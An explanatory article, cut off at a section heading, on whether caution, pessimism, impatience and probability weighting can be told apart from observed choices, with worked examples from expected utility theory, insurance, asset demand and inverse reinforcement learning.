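# Can inferring values from behavior separate risk attitudes from beliefs and time preferences?

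## How can one choice come from caution, pessimism or impatience?

Economists and psychologists have long tried to infer what people want from what they choose, and computer scientists now build machines that try to do the same. This is difficult because most important choices have uncertain and delayed results. Such a choice depends on how the person feels about risk, how likely they think each result is, and how much they mind waiting, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell how much each one contributed.

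Suppose a person can take $50 today or give it up for a venture that pays $100 in a year if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ventures of this kind succeed 80% of the time. The person finds the two options equally good. The venture pays $80 on average, but this person values it at only $50, and an observer would like to know what explains the $30 difference.

A little notation helps. Let x dollars have the value x^a to the person, where a is a number that differs between people. Let p be the chance of success that the person has in mind, and d the weight they put on value a year from now, relative to the same value today. The $50 is then worth 50^a and the venture d × p × 100^a. Setting the two equal and dividing by 50^a leaves

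d × p × 2^a = 1

Quite different people satisfy this equation.

| Person | a | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.322 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Impatient | 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 |

The cautious person knows the odds and does not mind waiting, but gets only 1.25 times as much value from $100 as from $50. The pessimist values every dollar equally and does not mind waiting, but thinks the venture has only a 50% chance of success. The impatient person knows the odds and values every dollar equally, but counts value a year away at 62.5% of value now. Mixtures also fit, because the choice gives only one equation for the three unknowns a, p and d. For example, someone with a = 0.6, p = 0.7 and d of about 0.94 is a little cautious, pessimistic and impatient, and makes the same choice.

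The sum behind the equation comes from expected utility theory. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values (utilities) of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility, and distinguishes using it to advise people from using it to describe what they do. An observer who infers values from behavior uses the theory in the second way.

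Utility curvature is the bend in the function from outcomes to their value, which here depends on a. When a is below 1, the function flattens as the sums grow, so for the cautious person the second $50 adds only a quarter as much value as the first. In expected utility theory, this bend fully determines a person's attitude to risk, as Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, a survey of economists' findings from insurance, betting and similar decisions. Other theories add further sources of caution, such as probability weighting, in which a person treats a known chance as larger or smaller than it is.

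The number p is a subjective probability, a fact about the person and not about the venture. Expected utility theory does not require it to be accurate. The econometrician Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived the theory in 1954 put no restriction on what people believe. The pessimist can therefore be perfectly consistent and still wrong about the odds. (Someone may also shy away from the venture because they do not know its odds, without thinking it likely to fail; economists call this ambiguity aversion.)

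The term d is a discount factor. The usual model, exponential discounting, applies the same factor again for each further year of delay, so for the impatient person a sure $100 two years away is worth 0.625 × 0.625 × 100, or about $39, today. An observer who overlooked the risk would see someone demanding $100 next year in place of $50 now, and would infer an interest rate of 100%. The impatient person's true rate is 60%, and the cautious person's is zero. In *Time discounting and time preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of estimates of discount rates, found "spectacular variation" between studies, and stressed the need to separate time preference from everything else that affects choices over time.

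An observer can measure a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person finds just as good as the gamble. If the venture paid out today, its certainty equivalent would be $80 for the impatient person, who objects only to the delay, and $50 for both the cautious person and the pessimist. So removing the delay identifies the impatient person but doesn't distinguish the cautious person from the pessimist.

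### Too few data, or the wrong kind

Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices in every situation observed. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) catalogs more than two dozen variants of these ideas and stresses that identification comes before estimation, because no estimator will converge to the true value of an unidentified quantity, however large the sample. If we observe only the choice between $50 and the venture, the three people in the table are observationally equivalent, and none of a, p and d is identified.

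This problem is different from having too little data. People's answers vary, so ten answers might only place someone's point of indifference between $40 and $60, while a thousand would narrow the range. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski distinguishes statistical inference, which deals with the limits of finite samples, from identification, which deals with the limits that would remain with an infinite sample. For the finite-sample problem, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which the preferences a researcher estimates from two-way choices converge on a single true preference as the number of choices grows, with applications to expected utility and exponential discounting.

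Observing more choices does not always separate the three explanations. Suppose the observer offers the same venture with every whole-dollar prize from $1 to $1 million, and each time finds the exact sum today that the person would take instead. For a prize of X dollars, that sum is X × (d × p)^(1/a). The factor multiplying X is one half for the cautious person, the pessimist and the impatient person, so all three name half the prize every time. The million answers establish only that factor, which the observer already knew at the start.

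Manski compares this kind of problem to watching people in front of mirrors. Someone who knew nothing of optics could watch any number of people and their reflections move together and never work out from that alone which was causing which. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that records of when people finish a task are not enough on their own to test for time preferences. The remedy there is richer data, such as direct evidence of how much a person values continuing with the task still undone.

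In the venture example, too, one answer to a new kind of question is more informative than a million answers to the old kind. If asked what sum today is as good as a sure $100 in a year, the cautious person and the pessimist will both say $100, while the impatient person will say $62.50.

An observer can also narrow the possible explanations without settling on one, which econometricians call partial identification. Suppose the observer assumes that the person does not actively like risk, so that a is at most 1. Then 2^a is at most 2, and the equation forces d × p to be at least 0.5. Since neither d nor p can exceed 1, neither can be below 0.5, and the observer can rule out a person who gives the venture a 30% chance. The range is narrower only because of the assumption about risk, however, and under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility," stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

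Explanations that fit one set of data equally well can make different predictions about new data, and the difference can matter for policy. Barseghyan and colleagues imagine households that each face a 5% chance of losing 10,000, in a market where economists know the demand for full insurance at every price. Households pay more than the average loss of 500. One explanation attributes this entirely to utility curvature. Another has households acting as though the chance of loss were 10%, either because they misjudge it or because they give a known chance extra weight, and needs much less curvature. Both fit the demand for full insurance perfectly, but their predictions differ if a regulator requires households to bear the first 2,500 of any loss. The equations imply that a household in the middle of the market, which would pay up to 1,500 for full cover, would pay about 1,340 for the reduced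 cover under the first explanation and about 1,220 under the second.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists use the term "revealed preference analysis" for inferring preferences from choices. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 version, an observer watches one person buy different bundles of goods as prices and income change, and works out what those purchases imply about the person's choices under other budgets. Manski regards this as more of a thought experiment than a practical proposal, since researchers seldom have such data on one person. Daniel McFadden's 1974 version instead uses a single choice from each of many people. In both versions, a choice shows only that the person likes the chosen option at least as well as the others available. Someone who takes the $50 has shown that d × p × 2^a is at most 1, and the observer needs a series of offers to find the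 point where it equals 1.

A bigger problem arises when people do not know what their choices will bring, because the observer must then infer their beliefs as well as their preferences. Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two goals (one purely selfish, one that gives equal weight to the other player's payoff) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types who do so because they expect smaller offers to be refused too often.

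Researchers commonly avoid this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski thinks this assumption has made the field less credible. In his example, young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what they would earn with more schooling. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings at all.

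Inverse reinforcement learning gives machines the same task. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as finding the reward function an agent is pursuing from its behavior. They noted that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. The method now works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, the largest published application they know of.

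Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard parts of a decision model. States are the situations a person can be in, such as holding the $50 offer, waiting on the venture, or having the $100. Actions are what the person can do in each state, such as taking the money or investing. Transition probabilities are the chances that an action leads from one state to another, such as the venture's 80%. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor shrinks rewards that come later.

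The last ingredient is a behavioral model, the assumed rule for how goals and beliefs lead to actions. The simplest rule is that the person always takes the best action. A popular alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. Under this rule, someone who values the $50 and the venture equally would take each half the time.

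Most of this work makes three further assumptions by default. First, the agent is risk-neutral, meaning here that it ranks plans by their average total reward, so any caution about dollars has to be included in the reward function. Second, the agent's beliefs are correct. The same transition probabilities describe both how the world works and how the agent thinks it works, so the model cannot represent a mistaken belief. Third, the observer knows the discount factor or picks one.

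Under these assumptions (p = 0.8 and d = 0.95), the equation gives 2^a = 1.32, which would mean that $100 is worth about a third more than $50 to the person. An algorithm with these settings would infer the same figure for all three people and fit each observed choice perfectly. The figure is roughly right for the cautious person but wrong for the pessimist and the impatient person, who both value $100 exactly twice as much as $50.

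A machine that acts for someone has to make decisions in situations where it has not observed that person's choices, and in those situations cautious, pessimistic and impatient people choose differently. If all three were told that such ventures succeed 80% of the time, the pessimist would want to invest, but the cautious and impatient people would be no more willing to invest than before because they already knew the success rate. Even an accurate prediction of someone's next choice is not enough to determine whether the machine should look for a safer option, correct a mistaken belief or find something that pays sooner.

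## When can choices tell caution from pessimism?

The cautious person and the pessimist both value the $100 venture at $50, but they would bet on it differently. Suppose an observer offers each of them a choice between two bets that pay $100 in a year. One pays if the venture succeeds, and the other pays if a wheel stops on red, where red visibly covers a share r of the wheel. The cautious person prefers the bet on the venture when r is below 80%, while the pessimist prefers it only when r is below 50%. Each is indifferent between the bets when r equals the probability they assign to the venture's success.

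This works because the value of the money cancels. Write P(E) for the probability that a person gives an event E, and u for the function from dollars to their value. A bet that pays $100 if E happens and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of P(E) × u(100) + (1 − P(E)) × u(0). Subtracting the same bet on another event, F, leaves

[P(E) − P(F)] × [u(100) − u(0)]

The second bracket is positive for anyone who would rather have $100 than nothing. Utility curvature changes its size but not its sign, so a person who prefers the bet on E must think E more likely. Both bets pay on the same date, so a discount factor would only multiply the whole expression, and the impatient person would also switch at 80%.

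Savage built his theory on comparisons like this. One of his axioms requires that someone who would rather bet on E than on F with one pair of prizes would do so with any other pair. According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), Bruno de Finetti's earlier method worked only for risk-neutral bettors, and Savage extended it to any risk attitude that stays the same whatever happens. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the measurement by using roulette odds as a yardstick, as with the wheel above. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) studies the resulting definition of probability.

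An observer can also measure utility in a way that cancels out beliefs. Suppose that raising the prize on an event from nothing to $m exactly makes up for a fixed loss if the event does not happen, and that raising it from $m to $100 makes up for the same loss. Both raises pay off with the same probability, so they must add equal utility, which puts the utility of $m halfway between that of nothing and that of $100. For the cautious person m is about 12, and for the pessimist it is 50. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* uses this to check the measurement, since midpoints found with bets on one event should also be midpoints in bets on another.

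### When money is worth more after one event than another

All of this assumes that $100 is worth the same to a person whichever event happens. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility, and it often fails.

An exposed homeowner believes the chance of a fire this year is 1%, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to them after a fire, when they would have everything to replace. Their choices give a dollar after a fire a weight of 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, and a dollar in a year without a fire a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.02, gives 2.94% and 97.06%. A worried homeowner, for whom a dollar is always worth the same but who believes the chance of a fire is 2.94%, has the same weights. Each would pay up to $29.41 for a policy that pays $1,000 after a fire, and they would make the same choices among any other payments that depend on whether the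 house burns down.

An observer who assumes state-independent utility will conclude that both homeowners believe the chance is 2.94%. If the true chance is 1%, the observer will think that the exposed homeowner, whose belief is correct, badly overestimates it. An adviser could reveal the difference between the homeowners by convincing both of the true figure. The worried homeowner would then pay no more than $10 for the policy, but the exposed homeowner would still pay $29.41.

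*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) sets out the general result that different beliefs can fit the same choices. Given any beliefs and utilities that fit a person's choices, we can replace the beliefs with any others that leave every event possible, as long as we multiply the utility in each event by the event's old probability divided by its new one. The product of probability and utility then stays the same in every event, so the choices don't change. Even a complete record of such choices therefore can't identify the person's beliefs.

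How much the homeowner would hate the fire itself doesn't affect their choice, because it lowers the expected utility of every option by the same amount. The problem arises only if the fire changes how much extra money is worth to them.

Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, with the case of Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change him, two of which an observer could detect. Suppose Mr. Smith gives the operation an even chance of success, and gives some part of the success event a 10% chance. Suppose also that he would become more cautious as a widower, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on the 10% event than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. If the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.1 ×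 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. This reversal breaks Savage's axiom about changing the prizes. Mr. Smith would break a different axiom if grief made him an ascetic who preferred less money to more.

But if his wife's death would only halve his enjoyment of money, his bets satisfy every axiom. An observer who follows Savage's method will then conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival, when he really gives her one half. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the observer will conclude that he thinks her death impossible. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

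Some theorists have since argued that state-independent utility is a harmless convention, because every way of splitting the product into belief and utility predicts the same bets. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting bets. An investor who consults a property expert wants the expert's forecast of house prices, and doesn't much care whether the expert is about to buy a house. The convention also poorly describes some of the decisions that economists study most. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) cites arguments that letting utility vary with events describes insurance more realistically.

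### Attempts to recover the belief

One remedy is to ask both homeowners what they would choose if the chance of a fire were 50%. The exposed homeowner would give a dollar after a fire three times the weight of a dollar without one, and the worried homeowner would give the two equal weight. Dividing these ratios out of their real choices shows that the exposed homeowner puts the chance of a fire at 1% and the worried homeowner puts it at 2.94%. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) gives axioms for this approach, including one that requires real and hypothetical preferences to be consistent.

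However, *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 axioms do not guarantee a unique probability, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical odds. A later system by Karni and Schmeidler improves on them. In the version presented in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person ranks ordinary bets and also ranks lotteries over pairs such as "a fire and $1,000," and the two rankings must agree within each event. But the lottery rankings are hypothetical too, because nobody can run a lottery whose outcomes include house fires. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in this way.

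Beginning in 1961, Jacques Drèze instead studied people who can influence the event they are betting on. How much a homeowner will spend to make a fire less likely depends on how much worse off a fire would leave them, and bets alone do not reveal that loss. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, finds that such a person's choices can still satisfy Savage's axioms. The approach cannot be used for events that have already happened or that the person cannot affect.

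Tsakas proposes real bets on a second event, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a disease has paralyzed a man, and his wife would value money much more if he recovered. An observer wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover. The man enters a drug trial in which he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which one he got. The method then has four steps.

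1. The observer offers her bets on drug against placebo that count only if he recovers. Money has the same value to her in all of those cases, so the bets reveal her belief. Say she thinks it 80% likely that he got the drug if he recovers.
2. The observer does the same for the case in which he stays paralyzed. Say her answer is 40%.
3. Her overall chance that he got the drug must be 50%. If R is her chance that he recovers, then 0.8R + 0.4(1 − R) = 0.5, so R is 25%.
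4. Recovery on the placebo has a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Since half of all patients get the placebo, she gives him a 10% chance of recovery without the drug, which is the belief she held before the trial.

A naive reading of her insurance choices could be far from this. Suppose she is risk-neutral and finds it just worth paying $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. If she actually gives him a 10% chance, her choice implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

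The method replaces one assumption with others that are easier to defend. She must not care which treatment he got once she knows how he is, she must accept the 50% figure, and the placebo must leave her original belief unchanged. Tsakas acknowledges that choices cannot test these three assumptions. The method also requires her to think the drug makes a difference, which choices can test, because her answers in the first two steps would be equal if she didn't. An observer who doubts one proxy can look for another, such as a gene that affects recovery and is carried by half of all men, or a diagnosis from a doctor who has a 50% chance of being a charlatan.

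### Beliefs that shift with the stakes

Even when utility is state-independent, caution and pessimism can be confused, because a person's beliefs might change with what they stand to win. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2016) describes someone betting on whether northern or southern Ghana will get more rain tomorrow. This person puts the chance of the north at 50% when either result pays $100, at 40% when the north pays $1,000, and at 20% when the north pays $10,000. They say luck is never on their side. Their choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, even though the reasoning sounds irrational. The paper proves that any preferences that satisfy the axioms have a continuum of pessimistic descriptions like this one, and a continuum of optimistic ones.

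The venture shows how to construct one. The cautious person believes the venture has an 80% chance of success and values x dollars at x^0.322. We need a pessimist who values every dollar equally but names the same certainty equivalent as the cautious person for every version of the venture.

| Venture pays, on success or failure | Cautious person's certainty equivalent | Chance of success the pessimist must believe |
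|---|---|---|
| $100 or $0 | $50 | 50% |
| $100 or $50 | $88 | 76% |
| $1,000 or $50 | $663 | 65% |

In the second row, for example, a 76% chance of an extra $50 on top of a sure $50 is worth about $88. The pessimist thinks each outcome is less likely when it pays more. A person with a fixed belief of 50%, like the original pessimist, would value that bet at only $75, so an observer could distinguish them from the cautious person. But no choice among bets on the venture can distinguish the cautious person from a pessimist whose beliefs shift in just this way.

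Dillenberger and colleagues separate caution from pessimism by adding gambles with known odds, such as a spin of a wheel. The cautious person would still value an 80% chance of $100 on the wheel at $50. The shifting pessimist, who distrusts luck in the world but accepts the wheel's odds, would value it at $80. More generally, the observer estimates utility curvature once from gambles with known odds and once from bets on events. If the curve from bets on events bends more, the extra bend is a sign of pessimism.

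The test assumes that the person uses known odds as stated and that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever kind of gamble it comes from. A rival model by Soo Hong Chew and Jacob Sagi drops the second assumption. It lets utility depend on the source of the uncertainty, which explains the same gap without pessimism. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would also show the gap.

The distinction matters when an expert, such as a doctor recommending a treatment, knows the true odds and wants to combine them with a client's own values. If the client is a pessimist of this kind and the expert infers utility from the client's choices under uncertainty in the standard way, the expert will overestimate the client's risk aversion and recommend something too cautious.

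### Caution as fear of the worst case

An exact formula links one common form of caution to pessimism. Suppose a person values x dollars at −exp(−θx), where a larger θ means more caution. Economists call this exponential utility. It has constant absolute risk aversion, so the person's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich they are. If V is the uncertain payoff and P the person's beliefs about it, the certainty equivalent is −(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θV)], where E_P is the average under P.

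Now consider someone who cares only about average payoffs but does not fully trust P. This person looks at every alternative belief Q, works out the average payoff under Q, and adds a penalty that is larger the further Q is from P. They value the gamble at the lowest total they can find. The penalty is 1/θ times the divergence of Q from P, D(Q‖P), which is the sum over outcomes of q × log(q/p). The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The two people always agree:

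−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θV)] = min over Q of { E_Q[V] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P) }

To see why, let Z = E_P[exp(−θV)], and define a tilted belief Q* that multiplies the probability p of each outcome v by exp(−θv)/Z. This moves probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Writing out the divergence of any Q from Q* gives

D(Q‖Q*) = D(Q‖P) + θ E_Q[V] + log Z

Dividing by θ and rearranging shows that the total the worst-case thinker minimizes is −(1/θ) log Z + (1/θ) D(Q‖Q*). Only the last term depends on Q. It is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*, so the minimum is −(1/θ) log Z, which is the cautious person's certainty equivalent.

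Suppose a bet pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, the chance of rain under P is 0.5, and θ = 0.02. Then Z is (1 + exp(−2))/2, or about 0.568, and the certainty equivalent is $28.3. Under the tilted belief, the chance of rain is 0.119 and the average payoff is $11.9. The penalty adds the other $16.4.

The match requires the penalty. Without a penalty, a risk-neutral person who believed that the chance of rain was 11.9% would value the bet at $11.90 and would disagree with the cautious person about other bets too.

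| Bet | Cautious person, or worst-case thinker with penalty | Risk-neutral person who believes 11.9% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if it rains | $28.3 | $11.9 |
| $100 if it stays dry | $28.3 | $88.1 |
| $10 if it rains | $4.75 | $1.19 |

The worst-case thinker fears dry weather when they have bet on rain and rain when they have bet on dry weather. They also fear less when less is at stake: with $10 on rain, their tilted belief is 45%. A person with a fixed belief does neither, so an observer could identify them just by swapping the sides of the bet. (A shifting pessimist in the style of Dillenberger and colleagues could also match the cautious person, with no penalty, by believing in a 28.3% chance of whichever result pays the $100.)

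Economists use the term "multiplier preferences" for preferences with this penalty. They use them in finance and other fields to model people who worry that their forecasts are wrong. As Dillenberger and colleagues report, Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that an observer cannot separate risk aversion from worry about a wrong model in people with these preferences. He warned that two economists could explain the same choices in these two ways and reach different conclusions about people's welfare, and no observation could show which explanation was right.

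### What investors' purchases can identify

In financial markets, an observer can see how much of each asset an investor buys as prices and wealth change. In *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand*, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017) ask what this observer could learn without knowing the investor's utility function, their future income or what the assets will pay. In their model, the investor splits their wealth between spending now and buying assets that pay out later, and has the same utility function in both periods.

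If an investor's utility function is smooth enough that its behavior near one point determines it everywhere, an observer can recover it from the investor's demand for assets. Recovering the investor's beliefs and discount factor requires a further condition. The investor's utility in each possible future state depends on which assets they bought, and no weighted combination of these utilities across states can stay constant as the purchases vary. If one did, the observer could shift probability among those states, adjust the discount factor to compensate, and predict exactly the same purchases. When both conditions hold, the observer can recover caution, beliefs and patience together.

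Choices cannot tell caution from pessimism when an investor has logarithmic utility, can buy only one risky asset, and has no other future income. The logarithm of the payoff is the logarithm of the amount bought plus the logarithm of the return, so beliefs about the return only add a constant to expected utility and don't affect how much the investor buys. If the discount factor is β, the investor always puts a share β/(1 + β) of their wealth into the asset. With β = 0.95, that share is 48.7%, whether they expect the price to double or to halve. An observer who knew that utility was logarithmic could calculate β from the share invested but would learn nothing about the investor's beliefs.

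Constant absolute risk aversion causes a different failure. Suppose an investor with exponential utility is unsure of next year's income and can buy only a safe asset. Their purchases depend on β and on their beliefs about income only through β × E[exp(−θ × income)]. With θ = 0.02 again, a perfectly patient investor who thinks that income is equally likely to be $100 or nothing will save exactly as much as one who is certain of $28.3. An investor who is certain of only $25 and has a discount factor of 0.936 will also save the same amount. This third investor's lower forecast raises their saving, and their impatience lowers it by the same amount.

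Adding more assets does not always help. Kübler and Polemarchakis show that the beliefs of investors with exponential utility can remain unidentified even if they can buy protection against every possible event, because the observer sees their purchases but not their income. As with the house fire, a hidden loss raises the value of an extra dollar. With θ = 0.02, a loss of about $55 triples that value, so an investor who expects the loss in an unlikely state makes the same purchases as one who expects no loss but thinks the state more likely.

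The observer can avoid these failures with the right assets and assumptions. If the investor can buy a safe asset and a risky one that pays a different amount in every state, the observer can identify their beliefs from demand even under exponential utility, provided that the investor's other income depends only on what the risky asset pays. A safe asset is enough if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as spending approaches zero. Logarithmic utility has this property, so the observer could learn the logarithmic investor's beliefs if that investor could also buy a safe asset.

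Kübler and Polemarchakis call it a strong assumption that the observer can see demand. The observer has to know how one investor's purchases would change with prices and wealth while the investor's beliefs stay fixed. But in a real market, a fall in an asset's price may change what the investor expects it to pay.

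## Can overweighting a small chance be told from overestimating it?

The pessimist values the $100 venture at $50 because they think it has a 50% chance of success. Another person could also value it at $50 while knowing that such ventures succeed 80% of the time. This person values every dollar equally and does not mind waiting, but because of probability weighting they treat an 80% chance as if it were 50% when deciding. Unlike the pessimist, they would not change their decision if told the true odds.

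People usually give small chances too much weight. Someone might know that a raffle ticket has a 5% chance of winning and still pay as if the chance were 13%. An observer who saw only the price would probably conclude that the buyer had overestimated the chance.

The main evidence for probability weighting comes from gambles with stated odds, where mistaken beliefs should not arise. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes an example that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 98% chance of $5 million. But when both probabilities are divided by 100, most people prefer the 0.98% chance of $5 million to the 1% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices, because dividing both expected utilities by 100 cannot change which is larger.

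### How rank-dependent utility works

In their original prospect theory of 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave each probability its own weight. In 1992 they proposed a formula for the weight, which for gains is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

with g = 0.61 for their median subject. This makes w(0.05) about 0.132, w(0.5) about 0.421 and w(0.95) about 0.793, so a person with these weights exaggerates small chances and plays down large ones.

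Weighting every outcome separately leads to absurd results when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has ten slightly different prizes between $99 and $100, each with a 10% chance. Each prize gets a weight of w(0.1), or 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86. Someone who valued every dollar equally would be willing to pay at least $184 for a gamble that can't pay more than $100.

John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) avoids this by weighting cumulative probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea in 1992. For a gamble over gains, the calculation has three steps.

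1. Order the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, find the chance of doing at least that well, and apply w to it.
3. Subtract the figure for the next better outcome. The difference is the outcome's weight.

The weights always add up to one. For example, a gamble might offer a 5% chance of $1,000, a 45% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing.

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of doing at least this well | w of that chance | Weight |
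|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| $100 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.289 |
| $0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.579 |

Someone who values every dollar equally would find this gamble worth about $161, although it pays only $95 on average.

Now suppose the 45% event pays $2,000 instead of $100. The 5% event still pays $1,000, but it ranks second, and its weight falls to w(0.5) − w(0.45), or about 0.025. If it paid the least of the three, its weight would be 1 − w(0.95), or 0.207. The same 5% event can therefore count as 13%, 2.5% or 21%, depending on what the other events pay. A fixed mistaken belief gives the event the same weight in all three gambles. (A person whose beliefs shift with the stakes, as in the paper by Dillenberger and colleagues, could still imitate the changing weights.)

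With only two outcomes, this difference usually disappears. If an event with probability p pays x and its absence pays a smaller sum y, the gamble is worth

w(p) × u(x) + (1 − w(p)) × u(y)

Someone who believes the event has probability w(p) and uses no weighting will apply the same formula as someone who believes it has probability p and weights it as w(p). The two will make the same choices for every pair of prizes in which the event pays more, so no number of such choices can distinguish them.

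An observer could tell overweighting from overestimating by also letting people bet against the event. The raffle player with a 13.2% weight on winning would value $100 at $13.20 if it were paid only when the ticket won, and at $79.30 if it were paid only when the ticket lost. These values add up to $92.50, but they would add up to $100 for someone who really believed the chance of winning was 13.2%. However, households can rarely bet on both sides of a risk. For example, they can buy fire insurance but not a policy that pays if the house doesn't burn down.

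### What insurance deductibles identify

The problem arises on a large scale in insurance. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied how customers of a large American insurer chose deductibles, the part of each claim that a household pays itself. Their main sample had 4,170 households that first bought both car and home policies from the company in the same year, 2005 or 2006. Each household chose one deductible for car collisions, one for other car losses, such as theft or hail damage, and one for the home. The researchers knew the exact menu of prices each household faced, and they used more than a million yearly records for each type of policy to estimate the household's chance of making a claim.

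The households were cautious. Raising the collision deductible from $500 to $1,000 would have lowered premiums by an average of $41 a year. At the average claim probability of 6.9%, it would have added about $35 a year in expected payments. Yet only 6.7% of households chose the $1,000 deductible.

Because the menus had more than two deductibles, the researchers could separate utility curvature from the weight households gave to the chance of a claim. In their example, a household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It might value every dollar equally and give a claim a weight of 10%, or it might use the true 5% and have a strongly curved utility function. In the first case it would pay another $25 to cut the deductible from $500 to $250, but in the second it would pay only $18.61, because curvature matters less as the possible loss shrinks.

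In the estimates, the weights accounted for most of the caution. The table shows the most a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500 if the policy with the $1,000 deductible cost $200.

| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight | Neither curvature nor overweighting | Curvature only | Overweighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | $10.00 | $14.12 | $41.73 | $57.20 |
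| 5% | 11.1% | $25.00 | $34.80 | $55.60 | $75.28 |
| 10% | 15.6% | $50.00 | $68.03 | $77.95 | $103.51 |

When the researchers instead forced the weights to equal the claim probabilities, their estimate of curvature was about twenty times as large. The pattern of overweighting stayed much the same when they let preferences differ between households and when they changed the form of the utility function.

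They also considered whether something other than weighting could produce these numbers. In one theory of loss aversion, people compare each result with what they expected and dislike falling short. For a claim with probability m, this theory implies a weight of m + L × m × (1 − m), where L is the strength of that dislike. A 2% chance gets a weight of 8.3% only if L is about 3.2, but a 10% chance would then get a weight of 39%, far above the estimated 15.6%. This kind of loss aversion therefore cannot explain the data alone, and neither can a similar theory based on disappointment.

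However, the researchers could not rule out mistaken beliefs. They assumed that households consider each policy separately, and each policy has only two outcomes, a claim or no claim. A household that knows its risk is 5% but gives it a weight of 11.1% will choose the same deductible as one that thinks its risk is 11.1%. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it doesn't affect predictions of simple choices like these. It does matter for public policy, because teaching households their true risks would help only if they had misjudged them.

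One of their supplementary estimates is weak evidence of misjudgment. When they let the weights vary separately for each type of policy, households differed most on non-collision damage to cars, the rarest kind of claim. The researchers suggest that people may have more accurate beliefs about more frequent events.

The same question arises in racetrack betting, where bets on longshots lose more money on average than bets on favorites. This could mean that bettors enjoy risk or that they give small chances too much weight. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers used American races to compare a model with only utility curvature to one with only probability weighting. The weighting model fit better. Their subtitle contrasts "risk-love" with "misperceptions," but a misperception in their model is mathematically the same as a weight. The track posts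 odds, but these are payouts that depend on what other people have bet, so bettors still have to judge each horse's chances. The result therefore favors distorted probabilities over a love of risk, but it does not show whether bettors misjudge the horses or knowingly overweight small chances.

### Using a change in rank

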